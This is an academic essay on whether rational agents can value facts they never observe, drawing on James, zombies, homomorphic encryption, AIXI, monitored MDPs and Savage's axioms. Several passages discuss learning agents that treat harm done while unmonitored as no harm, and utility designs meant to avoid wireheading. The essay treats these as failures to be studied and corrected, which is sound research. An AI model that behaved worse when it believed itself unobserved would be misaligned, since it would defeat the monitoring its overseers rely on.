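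Other philosophers deny that any further question remains once we know how a being behaves and how it works inside. They often cite Ludwig Wittgenstein's beetle thought experiment, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Imagine that everyone has a box that nobody else can look into, and everyone calls what is in their own box a "beetle". The word could be useful even if the boxes held different things or nothing, so whatever is in the box plays no part in the word's public meaning. Wittgenstein thought that the word "pain" gets its use by replacing natural expressions of pain such as crying, though he denied that it means crying.

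This is a more serious challenge to the occupant than step 1 was. If she learnt the word "pain" from creatures that cry out, it isn't obvious what she means when she applies it to a device that may have no comparable behaviour. She could say she means whatever goes on in people when they are hurt that makes her want to help them. Someone who thinks there is no further fact would answer that this is just their behaviour, dispositions and inner workings.

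Even if he is right, the occupant may not know whether the device would move towards warmth if it could, or whether it records damage to itself. If she decides that these are what she cares about in others, her choice still depends on facts hidden behind the wallpaper. She might also learn all of these facts and find that the device resembles a suffering animal in some ways and a thermostat in others. She would then have to decide how far her concern extends, and learning more about the device would not settle that.

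### The automatic sweetheart

James himself had defended a principle close to step 1, and he found a counterexample to his own use of it. In an 1898 lecture at Berkeley, he identified himself as a pragmatist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William James*. He argued there that "God" and "matter" could count as synonyms as long as we could deduce no different future consequences from the two ideas. If matter could do everything that God does, it would make no practical difference to say that one and not the other was behind the world.

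He used the passage again in *Pragmatism* in 1907. In a footnote in *The Meaning of Truth*, however, James says that he had noticed a flaw as soon as he gave the lecture. He had imagined an "automatic sweetheart", a body without a soul that nobody could tell apart from a living young woman. It would laugh, talk, blush and nurse us as tactfully and sweetly as if it had a soul. James says that certainly nobody would regard it as her full equivalent, because "our egoism craves above all things inward sympathy and recognition". We value kind treatment mainly as an expression of the feeling we believe is behind it. He thought that a world of matter would disappoint people in the same way, since they mostly want a God who recognises them inwardly and judges them with sympathy.

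James remained a pragmatist, and he left the passage about God and matter unaltered because he thought it was still a useful illustration. In his explanation, the practical difference comes from what a man believes about his sweetheart. Belief in the automatic sweetheart "would not work", because a man who believed she had no inner life would not get the satisfaction he wanted from her company.

That saves the principle but doesn't fully explain what the man wants. If he needs only the belief, then an automaton that fools him for the rest of his life is as good as a woman who loves him, which he would deny. Suppose that before meeting either, he can choose between them, knowing that he will forget the choice and always believe that a woman loves him. The two futures contain the same experiences and the same beliefs. If he would give up anything to have the woman, he cares about something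 other than his experiences and beliefs.

James attributes this preference to egoism. The man wants someone to love him and isn't concerned for the automaton's welfare, whereas the occupant is concerned for the device's. Selfishness is therefore broader than valuing only one's own experiences. A thoroughly self-centred person can still have a world-based utility function, because whether he gets what he wants can depend on what goes on in someone else's mind.

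### Singer's behaviourist reply

Singer's account of mind gives the verificationist a way to answer James. In 1911, Singer wrote that "Mind is not something inferred from behavior, it is behavior." Dennen reports that he then put it more accurately, saying that to believe a being has a mind is to expect it to behave in certain ways, and that further observation can confirm or refute this expectation.

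On this account, an automatic sweetheart that would pass every possible test is a woman with a mind, and calling her soulless adds nothing. A man who seriously doubted his sweetheart's love would have to expect her to do something that a loving woman wouldn't do, such as turn cold to him if he lost his money. If he insists that he expects nothing of the kind, now or ever, Singer's principles imply that he doesn't doubt her love.

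This is partly true as psychology. When we imagine an automaton, most of us probably imagine something that will sooner or later reveal itself, which may account for part of our dislike of it. The reply is also not limited to outward behaviour. When the psychologist Margaret Washburn asked Singer what he would do about a thinker who sits perfectly still, he answered that he would look for tiny movements, for instance in the tongue and the eyes. He would measure a pain with no visible cause by how much painkiller it took to reduce it.

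Singer's method applies quite directly to a device that might suffer from the cold. One of his examples was paramecia, single-celled organisms, in a trough of water. When an experimenter heats one end and cools the other, they gather where the temperature suits them best. Singer concluded that they have sensations, because they respond to the change in a way that serves their purposes, and he thought we could measure how small a change they notice. If we put many copies of the device in such a trough and they consistently moved towards the warm end to preserve themselves, they would have a sensation of cold in Singer's sense.

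But the occupant could learn all this and still wonder whether the cold hurts. Singer would tell her that her question has no meaning unless she can describe an experiment that would answer it. This repeats step 1 and has the same weakness. His account is most convincing as a description of what scientists can investigate, but it would have to cover everything that exists to show that the man who wants a loving sweetheart wants nothing beyond her behaviour.

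### Zombies and what we value in other people

Philosophers now mostly discuss zombies, a more extreme case than the sweetheart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines zombies as exactly like us in every physical respect but without conscious experiences. Few people think that any exist. They are important mainly because, if they are even possible, physicalism seems to be false.

A physicalist can therefore accept that an automatic sweetheart is possible, but not that a zombie is. James required only that nobody could tell the sweetheart from a woman, so she might run on clockwork of the wrong sort to produce feelings. Someone who thinks zombies are impossible can still use her to work out what he values in other people.

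In *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, the philosopher Uriah Kriegel imagines a zombie copy of himself that goes to his office, prepares his classes and sends papers to journals. He thinks this life could be useful or even inspiring to the zombie's family, colleagues and students, but that nothing in it could be good or bad for the zombie. He offers this as an intuition he finds compelling, not as an argument.

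He also describes the philosopher David Chalmers's test of what matters to us in others. Many people refuse to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. According to Chalmers, their reluctance shrinks enormously if they learn that the man is a zombie. Much of the reluctance remains if he is what Chalmers calls a Vulcan, who has experiences like ours except that none feels pleasant or unpleasant.

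| | What matches an ordinary person | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic sweetheart | Everything an observer can notice | All experience |
| Zombie | Every physical fact | All experience |
| Vulcan | Perception, memory, thought | Pleasant and unpleasant feeling |

If these reactions are typical, people don't care about others only for what they do, since the zombie does everything an ordinary man does. Nor do they care only about suffering. If the device behind the wallpaper were a Vulcan, the heat wouldn't make it more comfortable, but the occupant might still have a reason not to smash it.

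These reactions aren't very strong evidence about people's values, because the cases are far from anything we have met, and someone who says he is imagining a zombie may be imagining a conscious person who behaves a little stiffly. Nor can the reactions show that anyone ought to value consciousness in others, though they do show how easily people treat a fact they could never check as a reason to choose one action over another.

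In another of Kriegel's cases, God takes you away and leaves a zombie duplicate in your house. Kriegel says your family and students would not notice your absence, let alone be harmed by it. James would presumably say they had lost what they wanted most from you. Both could be right, because what is good for a person can differ from what she values. Your daughter's life might feel no worse to her, even though she wanted a parent who loved her and no longer has one.

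### Minds under encryption

The wallpaper hides the device from one room. Encryption could hide a mind from everyone. Homomorphic encryption is a method for computing with data that one can't read. As a toy example, suppose I hide the number 7 by adding a secret key, 20, and give you 27. You add 5 and return 32. When I subtract my key, I get 12, which is 7 + 5, although you never learnt that my number was 7. Full versions of the method can handle any computation f on any data x, so that

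Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x),

where Enc encrypts, Eval carries out the computation on the encrypted data and Dec decrypts the result.

Suppose someone encrypts a detailed simulation of a town and its inhabitants, starts running it, and destroys the only key. People outside can see the computer working, but its memory looks like random noise. They know the rule the computer applies at each step. But if that rule just advances a general-purpose computer by one step, they can't tell from it which program is running, or even whether the program has finished.

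The town is hidden in a different way from the device. The encrypted data and the public information that goes with it normally determine what the town's inhabitants are doing, so someone with unlimited computing power could work it out. Only the enormous amount of calculation prevents everyone else from doing the same. What the program is doing therefore isn't strictly a hidden state for an idealised agent that has seen the data. But whether the program feels anything may be a hidden state, since a person who could read every line of it might still not know.

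Encryption also poses a problem for verificationism. While the key exists, anyone who has it could observe the town, so claims about its inhabitants are meaningful even by strict standards. If the key is a number on a slip of paper in another country, burning the paper changes nothing in the computer. It would be very odd if this made the true claim "they are miserable" meaningless, just as it would be odd if the photon vanished on passing out of our reach. A verificationist could reply that the claim is still testable in principle, because someone could guess the key. But then he must accept that people can care about facts that nobody will ever discover.

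Whether the inhabitants feel anything depends on what a mind requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories of mind by what they require between a stimulus and an intelligent response: conscious experience, the right physical process or the right computation. Behaviourists accept any process that produces the response. If pain requires nerve cells, the townspeople feel no pain. If the right computation is enough, they may well feel it, though one could question whether a machine that processes encrypted numbers is carrying out that computation. A behaviourist looking at the computer from outside would find no behaviour to judge by, but with the decryption key he would find people who limp and complain.

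An altruist who has to decide whether to keep the computer running can still use expected utility. Suppose that she values the town at 40 units if its inhabitants are happy and at −60 if they are miserable, that she gives misery a probability of p, and that the electricity costs 5. Keeping it on is then worth

40(1 − p) − 60p − 5 = 35 − 100p,

while switching it off is worth 0. She should keep it running if p is below 0.35. If she also objects to ending lives that people want to continue, she will need a higher p before she switches it off.

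She may have evidence about p even though she can't look inside. One argument is that a happy town's creators would have wanted to reassure outsiders, and that cryptography offers ways to prove some facts about a computation without revealing the rest. If the creators of the happiest towns supply such proofs, the towns without them are worse on average, which gives the creators of the next happiest a reason to supply proofs too, until only the worst towns have none. The argument assumes that the creators knew how to give a proof, that they and the outsiders agree about what a good life is, and that they expected an audience. They might instead have been hiding from someone who wanted to destroy them, and whoever burnt the key may not have asked the inhabitants.

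She might also be able to help without finding out whether anyone needs it. In many of these schemes, anyone can encrypt new data, but only the key holder can decrypt it. If she knew how the town's program was laid out, she could add a hidden program that checked whether the inhabitants were suffering and relieved them if they were. An altruist could think this well worth doing, even though no report would ever come out and her own experiences would be the same whether the program saved thousands of people from misery or found nobody there.

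### Indifference to hidden minds

Compare this with the choices of someone who values only her own experiences. In the wallpaper case, let p be the probability that the device is sentient. For an occupant who counts its suffering equally with her own, heating it is better than leaving it cold by

10p − 2,

so she heats it whenever p is more than 0.2. An occupant who counts only her own experiences would leave it cold even if she were certain that it was in agony. She would also switch off the encrypted town to save the electricity. If someone offered her a small sum to have her friends replaced by automatic sweethearts' equivalents in friendship, and to forget the offer, she would take it.

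Most people would find her appalling, but her preferences can still satisfy all the axioms. She can also agree with everything the altruist believes. She may accept that the device has a 0.3 chance of being sentient, that the colonists live on after their ship passes out of reach, and that the townspeople have been miserable for years. She understands these facts but gives them no weight in her utility function.

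One could call this agent arbitrary for caring about her own pain but not about an identical pain felt by a creature hidden behind the wallpaper. She can reply that everyone's concern stops somewhere, and the axioms of coherence don't determine where. An opponent who thinks reason requires her to weigh equal pains equally needs a moral argument for that.

Verificationism would have supported the rule that an agent must be indifferent between outcomes that feel the same to her, because it implies that such outcomes never really differ. Without it, an agent who values only her own anticipated experiences has no grounds for calling the altruist irrational. She also cannot ignore questions about sentience, since a successor that had all her memories but felt nothing would be worthless to her.

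## When valuing hidden states and valuing observations lead to the same choices

An altruist who heats the device behind the wallpaper never finds out whether she helped anyone, and she has to choose based on what she has seen and done. The reader of *The Domain of Your Utility Function* who said that agents must reconstruct the world from their percepts therefore concluded that the world-based functions an agent can calculate are a subset of the perception-based ones.

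The mathematics behind this argument is sound. For any world-based utility function, we can construct a score for observation histories that leads to exactly the same choices. But the construction uses more than percepts, which affects what we can conclude about the agent's values.

### From a utility for worlds to a score for histories

Let u(w) be a world-based utility function of complete world histories, w, and let h be the agent's complete observation history, including its actions. Each w contains exactly one h. Given h, the agent's prior determines a probability P(w | h) for each w, so we can define

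V(h) = Σ P(w | h) · u(w),

where the sum is over all w. V(h) is the expected value of u given everything the agent has done and seen.

A policy, π, is a rule that tells the agent what to do after any history so far. An agent that scores histories by V gives a policy the expected score

Σ P(h | π) · V(h) = Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(w | h) · u(w) = Σ P(w | π) · u(w),

where the outer sums in the first two expressions are over h. The last expression is the expected utility of the policy for an agent that values the world according to u. The two agents therefore rank all policies in the same way. This is an application of the law of total expectation, which also explains why a school's average mark equals the average of its class averages, weighted by class size.

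In the wallpaper case, the occupant chooses once and then sees only wallpaper, so there are two possible histories:

V(heat, wallpaper) = 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × (−2) = −2

V(leave cold, wallpaper) = 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3.

An agent that maximises V heats the device, as the altruist does, even though it would see the same wallpaper either way. A function that counts only percepts and the loss to the agent gives −2 for heating the device and 0 for leaving it cold, so an agent that maximises that function leaves it cold. Both functions depend only on the observation history, but only V reflects what the device might be feeling.

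Under V, the agent also has the right reasons to look for evidence. Suppose the occupant could use a perfect sentience detector and heat the device only if it is sentient. This plan has an expected score of 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 0 = −0.6. Her best option without the detector scores −2, so she should give up as much as 1.4 units to use it. An agent that counts only percepts and costs would give up nothing, because it would leave the device cold whatever the detector showed.

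Engineers use the same construction for machines that can't observe their whole situation. In an example from Kaelbling (1998), a robot is in a corridor with four positions, and all of them look alike except the third, which is its goal. At first it is equally likely to be in any of the other three. It tries to move east, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it west, unless a wall stops it. If it tries this twice without seeing the goal, the probability that it is at the eastern end rises from 0.333 to 0.736. Its probabilities for all four positions make up its belief state, b. The robot then scores an action a by its expected reward,

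Σ b(s) · R(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for doing a in position s. Kaelbling notes that the robot seems to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". But if it forms its beliefs using a correct model, the rewards it expects are right on average. It can't do better by just persuading itself that it has reached the goal.

### What the result requires

The proof requires a fixed prior. Suppose the occupant calculates V using a 0.3 probability that the device is sentient, and later decides that 0.1 is more reasonable. Leaving the device cold now has an expected utility of −1, which is better than the −2 for heating it, but heating it still scores higher on the old V. An ideal Bayesian agent would change its probabilities only in response to new percepts, which are already part of h. People also change theirs by thinking. If the occupant works out that one theory of pain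 makes no sense, her probability that the device is sentient may change without any new percept, and no fixed function of her observation history can reflect that change.

The history must also include her actions. Suppose the heating bill goes straight to her bank and she never sees it. If we left out her actions, both histories would be "wallpaper" and would have to get the same score. We couldn't say what that score should be without knowing what she does, since the expected utility is −2 if she always heats the device and −3 if she never does. Hibbard similarly argues in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent learns how its environment works from both its actions and its observations, so a utility function based on its model has to take both as inputs.

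Including actions is enough only if her policy π affects the world through her actions alone. If a mind reader turned on the heating whenever he saw that she intended to leave the device cold, her policy would carry information about the device that h did not. We would then have to replace P(w | h) with P(w | h, π), and V would depend on π as well as h.

Finally, the agent must keep the information from its history that bears on u. Kaelbling's robot can forget its individual moves as long as it keeps its belief state, but an agent that also values past events must also keep the relevant facts about them. If someone erases those facts from its memory, it can no longer calculate V, and its choices may differ from those that are best according to u.

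The sums must also converge, which they always do if u is bounded. If u falls without limit as the number of possible victims grows, V(h) may be undefined.

The equivalence also fails under a common shortcut, which is to use only the single most probable model of the environment. Hibbard takes this shortcut, though he defines the utility of a history as an average over the environment's hidden states, as in the formula for V. The shortcut works well if the most probable model contains a hidden variable that makes the device sentient with probability 0.3. But suppose the agent has two rival models, one in which the device is sentient and a more probable one in which it isn't, and no percept can change which is more probable. The agent then acts as if the device certainly felt nothing and leaves it cold, although averaging over both models would have led it to turn on the heat.

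### What the occupant values

The reader of de Blanc's essay was therefore right about behaviour. If an agent with a world-based utility function has a fixed prior and meets the other conditions, it would act the same way if it instead maximised a certain function of its observation history. De Blanc's definition mentions only perceptual signals, so the reader's argument needs a slightly broader definition that includes actions.

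Perception-based functions are a subset of world-based ones, not the other way round as the reader claims. The observation history h is part of the history of the world w, so every function of h is also a function of w that ignores everything else. Most functions of w can't be written as functions of h. For example, the occupant's utility function gives −10 to one world and 0 to another in which she leaves the device cold and sees the same wallpaper, while V gives both worlds −3. The reader's claim is really about which functions an agent can calculate from its evidence, and the occupant can indeed calculate V(h) but can't find out u(w).

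To see why V is not what she values, we can change her prior to 0.1:

| | Heat | Leave cold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| u if the device is sentient | −2 | −10 | Heat |
| u if the device is not sentient | −2 | 0 | Leave cold |
| V with a prior of 0.3 | −2 | −3 | Heat |
| V with a prior of 0.1 | −2 | −1 | Leave cold |
| Percepts and cost only | −2 | 0 | Leave cold |

The first two rows don't depend on the prior. She cares about the device's suffering as much as before, but thinks the device is less likely to suffer. V changes because it combines what she wants with what she believes. If V were what she valued, we would have to say that she now cares less about "leave cold, wallpaper" for its own sake, which is a strange description of someone who has only become more sceptical about sentient devices.

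We also can't recover u from V. Another occupant might think the device is sentient with probability 0.6 but give its suffering a weight of only 5. Leaving it cold would score 0.6 × (−5) = −3 for her as well. As long as no percept bears on whether the device is sentient, the two women will make the same choice at any price of heating. But if they both learnt that it was sentient, the first would pay up to 10 units to heat it and the second only up to 5.

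Someone could answer that describing an agent's values only summarises her choices, so if two functions predict the same choices, there is no fact about which one she has. This has some force for hidden states, because we usually separate a person's probabilities from her values by offering her bets, and nobody could settle a bet on whether the device is sentient. But this answer doesn't favour the perception-based description over the world-based one. The world-based description also has the advantage of explaining, with a single u, why she would choose differently if she had a different prior.

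A hedonist might try to use V in another way, to describe a woman who values only her own satisfaction, which always equals V(h) once she has made her choice. She would heat the device whenever the altruist would, but for a feeling she could in principle get by other means. The two women would choose differently between a true outcome and a pleasant illusion.

Some agents do value their own beliefs, and their preferences can have a different mathematical form from V. For a given action, V is a weighted average, so its graph against the probability of sentience is a straight line. Suppose a man hates being unsure and scores his state of mind at 1 if he is certain either way and 0 if he is at 50%. No utility function that depends only on his action and on whether the device is sentient gives this result, because no straight line is high at both ends and low in the middle. *Value of Information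 and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) notes more generally that some decision problems defined on beliefs don't correspond to any problem defined on hidden states. A world-based function could describe the man only if it included his own state of mind as part of the world he cares about.

### AIXI and Dewey's agents

The best-known mathematical model of an agent that values percepts is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI acts in an unknown environment and receives percepts, each of which includes a number called a reward. Its prior gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, and favours those with short programs, as in Solomonoff induction. It updates these probabilities as percepts arrive. It maximises what *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls "expected cumulative reward averaged over all computable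 environments". No computer could run AIXI, but it gives a precise account of ideal behaviour for an agent that starts out knowing almost nothing.

AIXI's utility function adds up the rewards it receives, usually giving less weight to later ones. In the occupant's place, it would heat the device only if it expected this to increase the numbers it receives. It wouldn't need any belief about what is behind the wallpaper. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes a related agent that learns to predict its own future rewards from its history, without modeling its environment. It can do this because its history contains many past rewards. The occupant could not learn to predict u this way, since no values of u appear in her history.

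AIXI also shows how much can depend on a prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives two priors of the same general kind that make AIXI misbehave drastically, because it never explores enough to correct their bias. An agent that explored more could have discovered its mistake in those cases, but more exploration wouldn't correct a bias about a hidden state.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter and Cole Wyeth let AIXI maximise any continuous utility function of its history. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can claim a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/t at step t, waiting one more step always earns more than claiming it now, but never claiming it earns nothing. Each policy would still have the same value under V as under u, but no policy would maximise either.

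We would have to add hidden states to this generalised AIXI before we could give it the occupant's V. An environment in Wyeth and Hutter's mathematics is just a rule that gives the probability of each percept after each history. A room with a sentient device and a room with an unfeeling one follow the same rule, so they count as the same environment, and there are no separate states w for P(w | h) to apply to.

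Hibbard's programs have such states. His example is his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He is confident that they are in the kitchen, and since he can't hear them, he thinks they are resting. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he judges that they are reasonably happy from his model of the world, not from his current percepts. The designer of an artificial agent has to describe what matters before the agent has learnt its model, then hope that something in the model fits the description. This may be manageable for dogs, but it would be much harder for sentience, since we might not be able to tell whether a device is sentient even from a full physical description of it.

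Wyeth and Hutter also consider hypotheses that stop making predictions at some point, which many researchers interpret as the agent's death. In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses 1 or 2 and receives that many units of reward. Each time it chooses 2, there is a 1/2 chance that the sequence stops before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. If stopping means death and death is worth nothing, always choosing 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, while always choosing 2 is worth only 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. But stopping could just mean that the hypothesis makes no further predictions. If the agent then assumes that it will get the lowest possible reward, 1, at every step from then on, always choosing 2 is worth 4/3 and is the better policy. The agent could find out that it had survived choosing 2, but never that it had died.

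Daniel Dewey proposed a different alternative to AIXI in 2011. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes his "observation-utility maximizer", which predicts what will happen if it acts in a certain way and applies its own utility function to the predicted history, where a reward-maximising agent would predict what reward it will receive. Dewey also allowed the agent to be unsure which utility function is the right one. If P(U | h) is the probability of a candidate U given the history, the agent scores h by

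Σ P(U | h) · U(h),

where the sum is over the candidates. This has the same structure as V, except that the hidden fact is which utility function the agent ought to have. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents the approach as an attempt to optimise the state of the environment according to a true utility function that the agent doesn't know.

Another reader of de Blanc's essay was puzzled that de Blanc had advised Dewey on a paper using the kind of utility function he had attacked two years earlier, and wondered whether he had changed his mind. De Blanc need not have changed his mind, because a utility function that takes histories as inputs can be the V of an agent that cares about the world. The mathematics alone doesn't show which kind of function the designer had in mind.

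### Learning when rewards are out of sight

An agent that already has sensible probabilities for the hidden states can use V to choose what to do. An agent that learns by trial and error normally finds out what is valuable from the rewards it receives, so it needs another method when they don't arrive. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem. In its main example, a household robot gets feedback from its owner. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no negative reward, but the spill is just as bad. The paper's framework therefore separates the reward an action earns from the reward the agent sees, and the agent's task is to maximise the reward earned.

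One experiment tested several learning methods on a grid of nine squares. The agent gained 1 unit of reward for reaching the goal and lost 10 for stepping on certain squares. In two versions, it could see the reward for a move only if it gave up 0.2 units for monitoring. The best policy was to avoid the bad squares and reach the goal without giving up reward for monitoring.

| How the agent treats a reward it can't see | What it learns to do |
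|---|---|
| Counts it as zero | Walks over the bad squares unmonitored, then pays to see the reward at the goal |
| Learns nothing from that move | Pays for monitoring all the time |
| Fills in the average reward it has seen for the same move | Follows the best policy |

The first agent makes the same mistake as an occupant who counts only percepts and costs: both treat harm they can't see as no harm. The third agent replaces the missing reward with its expected value, which is roughly what V requires. It succeeded in all three versions of the task, including one in which it had to press a button to turn monitoring on or off. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) explains that such buttons make learning difficult because an agent has to press one to learn the rewards, even though pressing it is wasted effort once the agent knows them.

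Parisi and colleagues prove that the third method finds the best policy in the long run if the agent can keep returning to every situation, if it can see each action's reward in at least some circumstances, and if the monitor never shows it a false reward. The device behind the wallpaper does not meet the second condition. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" if its rewards are never observable, meaning that no agent could learn the best policy from experience.

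One response is to assume the worst about what the agent can't observe. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can go up to some gold, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see, which may be another snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. After enough attempts to find out which, the agent assumes it is a snake and takes the gold, even if the treasure is there. An agent that maximised V would go left if its prior made the treasure likely enough.

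This rule doesn't need a prior, but it depends heavily on which possibilities the agent considers. If the occupant knows that heating the device prevents any suffering, her worst possible result is −2 if she heats it and −10 if she doesn't, so she will heat it. The agent that Kazemipour and colleagues describe would have no such knowledge about a reward it had never seen. It would assume the worst about the device after either action, which gives −12 for heating and −10 for leaving it cold, so it would save the 2 units. Neither choice depends on the probability of sentience, whether that is 0.3 or 0.1.

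*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* starts by replacing unseen rewards with their expected values, and notes that this preserves expected utility but not Bayesian regret. Regret measures how much worse an agent does on average than a reference agent that knows the true environment from the beginning. In the wallpaper case, a reference agent that knew whether the device was sentient would average −0.6, as the occupant would with a free detector. The occupant's best option is worth −2, so her regret is 1.4. If we replace u with V, the reference agent still knows exactly how the percepts behave, but it must score histories as if it didn't know whether the device was sentient. It then also gets −2, so the regret is zero.

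The two functions lead to the same choice but give different assessments of how well the occupant is doing. By V, she has made the perfect choice and has nothing left to learn, whereas by u, her ignorance loses her 1.4 units on average, even though she can do nothing about it. The assessment by u fits how most altruists would see her situation, because they would still want to know whether the device was suffering after they had calculated the average.

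The essay avoids unlearnable problems by considering only rewards that the agent could estimate through some experiment. Its example is an agent that wants to make paperclips inside a closed box, using levers on the outside. The agent can open a shutter to look, but opening it sets off the machinery and ruins any paperclips inside. To keep its paperclips, the agent has to leave them unseen most of the time, but it can learn which levers to pull by occasionally looking and losing a batch. The device has no shutter, so it falls outside this theory. The essay excludes such cases because no agent could learn what to do in them, but that doesn't rule out caring about them.

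Death causes a similar difficulty. The essay imagines a robot bodyguard that can save its client only by blocking bullets with its own body. If the robot receives the same blank percept forever after it is destroyed, and its reward depends only on what it can observe, then it values dying in vain and dying to save the client equally. One solution is to have many "dead" states that produce the same blank percept but carry different rewards. The robot can then prefer sacrifices that are likely to work, as the soldier with the grenade does, but the theory no longer guarantees that it will learn which sacrifices those are.

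## What the axioms of rational choice demand of an agent that values experience

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow any kind of outcome, so a woman who cares only about feeling glad that a well works can satisfy them. Savage's axioms are harder for her to satisfy because they govern how outcomes relate to states of the world, and what she feels when she gets something can depend on what she would have got in another state.

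In Savage's framework, a state settles everything relevant that the agent doesn't control, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar are the only horses in a race. One betting slip pays 10 dollars if Ash wins, another pays 10 dollars if Birch wins, and both pay nothing if Cedar wins. If you prefer the first slip, you should still prefer it after the bookmaker changes both slips to pay 50 dollars if Cedar wins. Under Savage's second postulate, the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those consequences should not affect the choice between them.

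Anyone who maximises expected utility obeys it. If acts f and g agree outside an event A, then

EU(f) − EU(g) = Σ p(s) · [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))],

where the sum covers only the states in A, because everything else cancels.

Savage illustrated the postulate with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win, and therefore buys it. *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that this example doesn't quite fit, because the postulate relates four acts and the businessman compares only two. It better illustrates dominance, the simpler idea that we should choose an act that is better however things turn out. An agent that values knowledge can violate both the postulate and dominance.

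### When a prize carries news

Suppose the woman who paid for the well will get no letter about it. The charity will send her a gift, either a mug or a tea towel, and it lets her choose the rule that decides which. Each gift is worth 10 to her. Knowing whether the well works is worth another 1, whether the news is good or bad, because she hates wondering.

| If the well works | If it has failed | Does the gift tell her? | Value |
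|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Towel | Yes | 11 |
| Towel | Towel | No | 10 |
| Mug | Mug | No | 10 |
| Towel | Mug | Yes | 11 |

If the gift for a failed well is a towel, she prefers a mug as the gift for a working well, by 11 to 10. If the gift for a failed well is a mug, she prefers a towel for a working one, again by 11 to 10. Her preference switches even though only the gift for a failed well has changed. Since that gift is the same under both rules she is comparing in each case, the switch violates the sure-thing principle.

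Rommeswinkel, Chang and Hsu (2023), in *Preference for Knowledge*, establish the general result. In their version of Savage's model, the outcome an agent receives tells it something about which event has occurred, and they find that valuing this knowledge is inconsistent with the sure-thing principle and several of Savage's other axioms. They also show what such preferences can look like. The agent ranks acts by

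V(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) + k(Π),

where Π is the partition that f generates, which groups together the states in which f yields the same outcome, and k is the value of learning which group the true state belongs to. The first term obeys the sure-thing principle. The second can't, because whether a towel tells the woman anything depends on what she would have received if the well had worked.

The violation can also occur when one gift is better than the other. Suppose the towel is worth 10.5 and the well has an even chance of working. A towel either way gives her 10.5. A mug if the well works and a towel if it fails gives her 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10.5 + 1 = 11.25, so she prefers this rule even though its gift is never better and sometimes worse. This also breaks Savage's third postulate. Under that postulate, if she prefers a certain towel to a certain mug, she must also prefer the towel in any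 event she thinks possible.

More news is not always better in this model. Rommeswinkel and his co-authors describe a case where k has two parts, the value of knowing about a particular question and a penalty for processing information. The penalty grows with the information's Shannon entropy, a measure of the average amount of information in bits. Suppose that knowing whether the well works is worth 1 to the woman and that each bit subtracts 0.4. A gift that reveals only whether the well works carries one bit and adds 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 to its own value. If there were four gifts, each also revealing how a coin had landed, each would carry two bits and add only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

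The paper presents its result as a criticism of the idea that a rational agent must obey Savage's axioms. The woman seems reasonable enough. She has made no mistake about the probabilities, and many people would give up something to stop wondering.

An altruist with no interest in her own peace of mind could show the same pattern, since people also want knowledge in order to use it. If she learned from a towel that the well had failed, she could pay for repairs. But she can easily satisfy the sure-thing principle by describing the consequences more fully. One rule leads to a towel and a repaired well, and the other to a towel and a broken well, which are different outcomes in the village. The woman who only hates wondering can't point to any such difference outside her own head.

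### Wanting to be able to prove it

Some agents care less about what they will know than about what they will be able to show. Rommeswinkel (2025), in *Preference for Verifiability*, models a firm that wants to prove to its critics that it has reduced carbon emissions. Let E(s) be the most precise event that the firm can prove has occurred when the true state is s. The firm assumes that its critics will give it credit only for the worst result consistent with its proof, so it ranks acts by

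U(a) = Σ p(s) · min u(a(t)),

where the minimum is over the states t in E(s). A firm with the opposite aim wants to avoid blame, and points to the best result consistent with whatever its critics can prove. Its formula has a maximum in place of the minimum.

These rules give extreme answers in the wallpaper case, where nobody can prove anything about the device. An occupant who wanted proof that no harm was done would score heating the device at −2 and leaving it cold at −10. She would heat it unless she dismissed the possibility of sentience altogether. An occupant who wanted only deniability would score heating it at −2 and leaving it cold at 0, so she would leave it cold even if she were 99% sure that it was suffering. If everything about the device were going to be revealed afterwards, both would maximise expected utility, as the altruist does.

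An agent that can prove only some states may choose worse than if it could prove none. In one of Rommeswinkel's examples, a firm is 99% sure that buying renewable energy certificates would save 100 megatons of carbon dioxide and planting trees only 70. In one unlikely state, trees would save 70 megatons and certificates 60. In another, both would save about 10, with certificates very slightly ahead. If the firm can prove nothing, it compares the worst cases and buys the certificates, as an expected utility maximiser would. If it can prove only the state that favours trees, it may plant trees, which on average saves far less carbon.

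### Writing the knowledge into the outcome

People usually repair the woman's preferences as they do those of Allais's gamblers, by including the experience in the outcome. The gamblers' "nothing" becomes "nothing, with regret", and her towel becomes either "a towel, and she knows" or "a towel, and she is left wondering". If the towel itself is worth 10.5, these outcomes are worth 11.5 and 10.5. Two rules that both give her a towel when the well has failed then have different consequences in that state, because only one relieves her curiosity, so her preferences no longer violate the sure-thing principle.

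Someone who thinks that only experiences matter should welcome this, because on that view the consequences should have been experiences from the start, and listing mugs and towels was only shorthand. But if the consequences are experiences, Savage's theory requires acts that nobody could perform.

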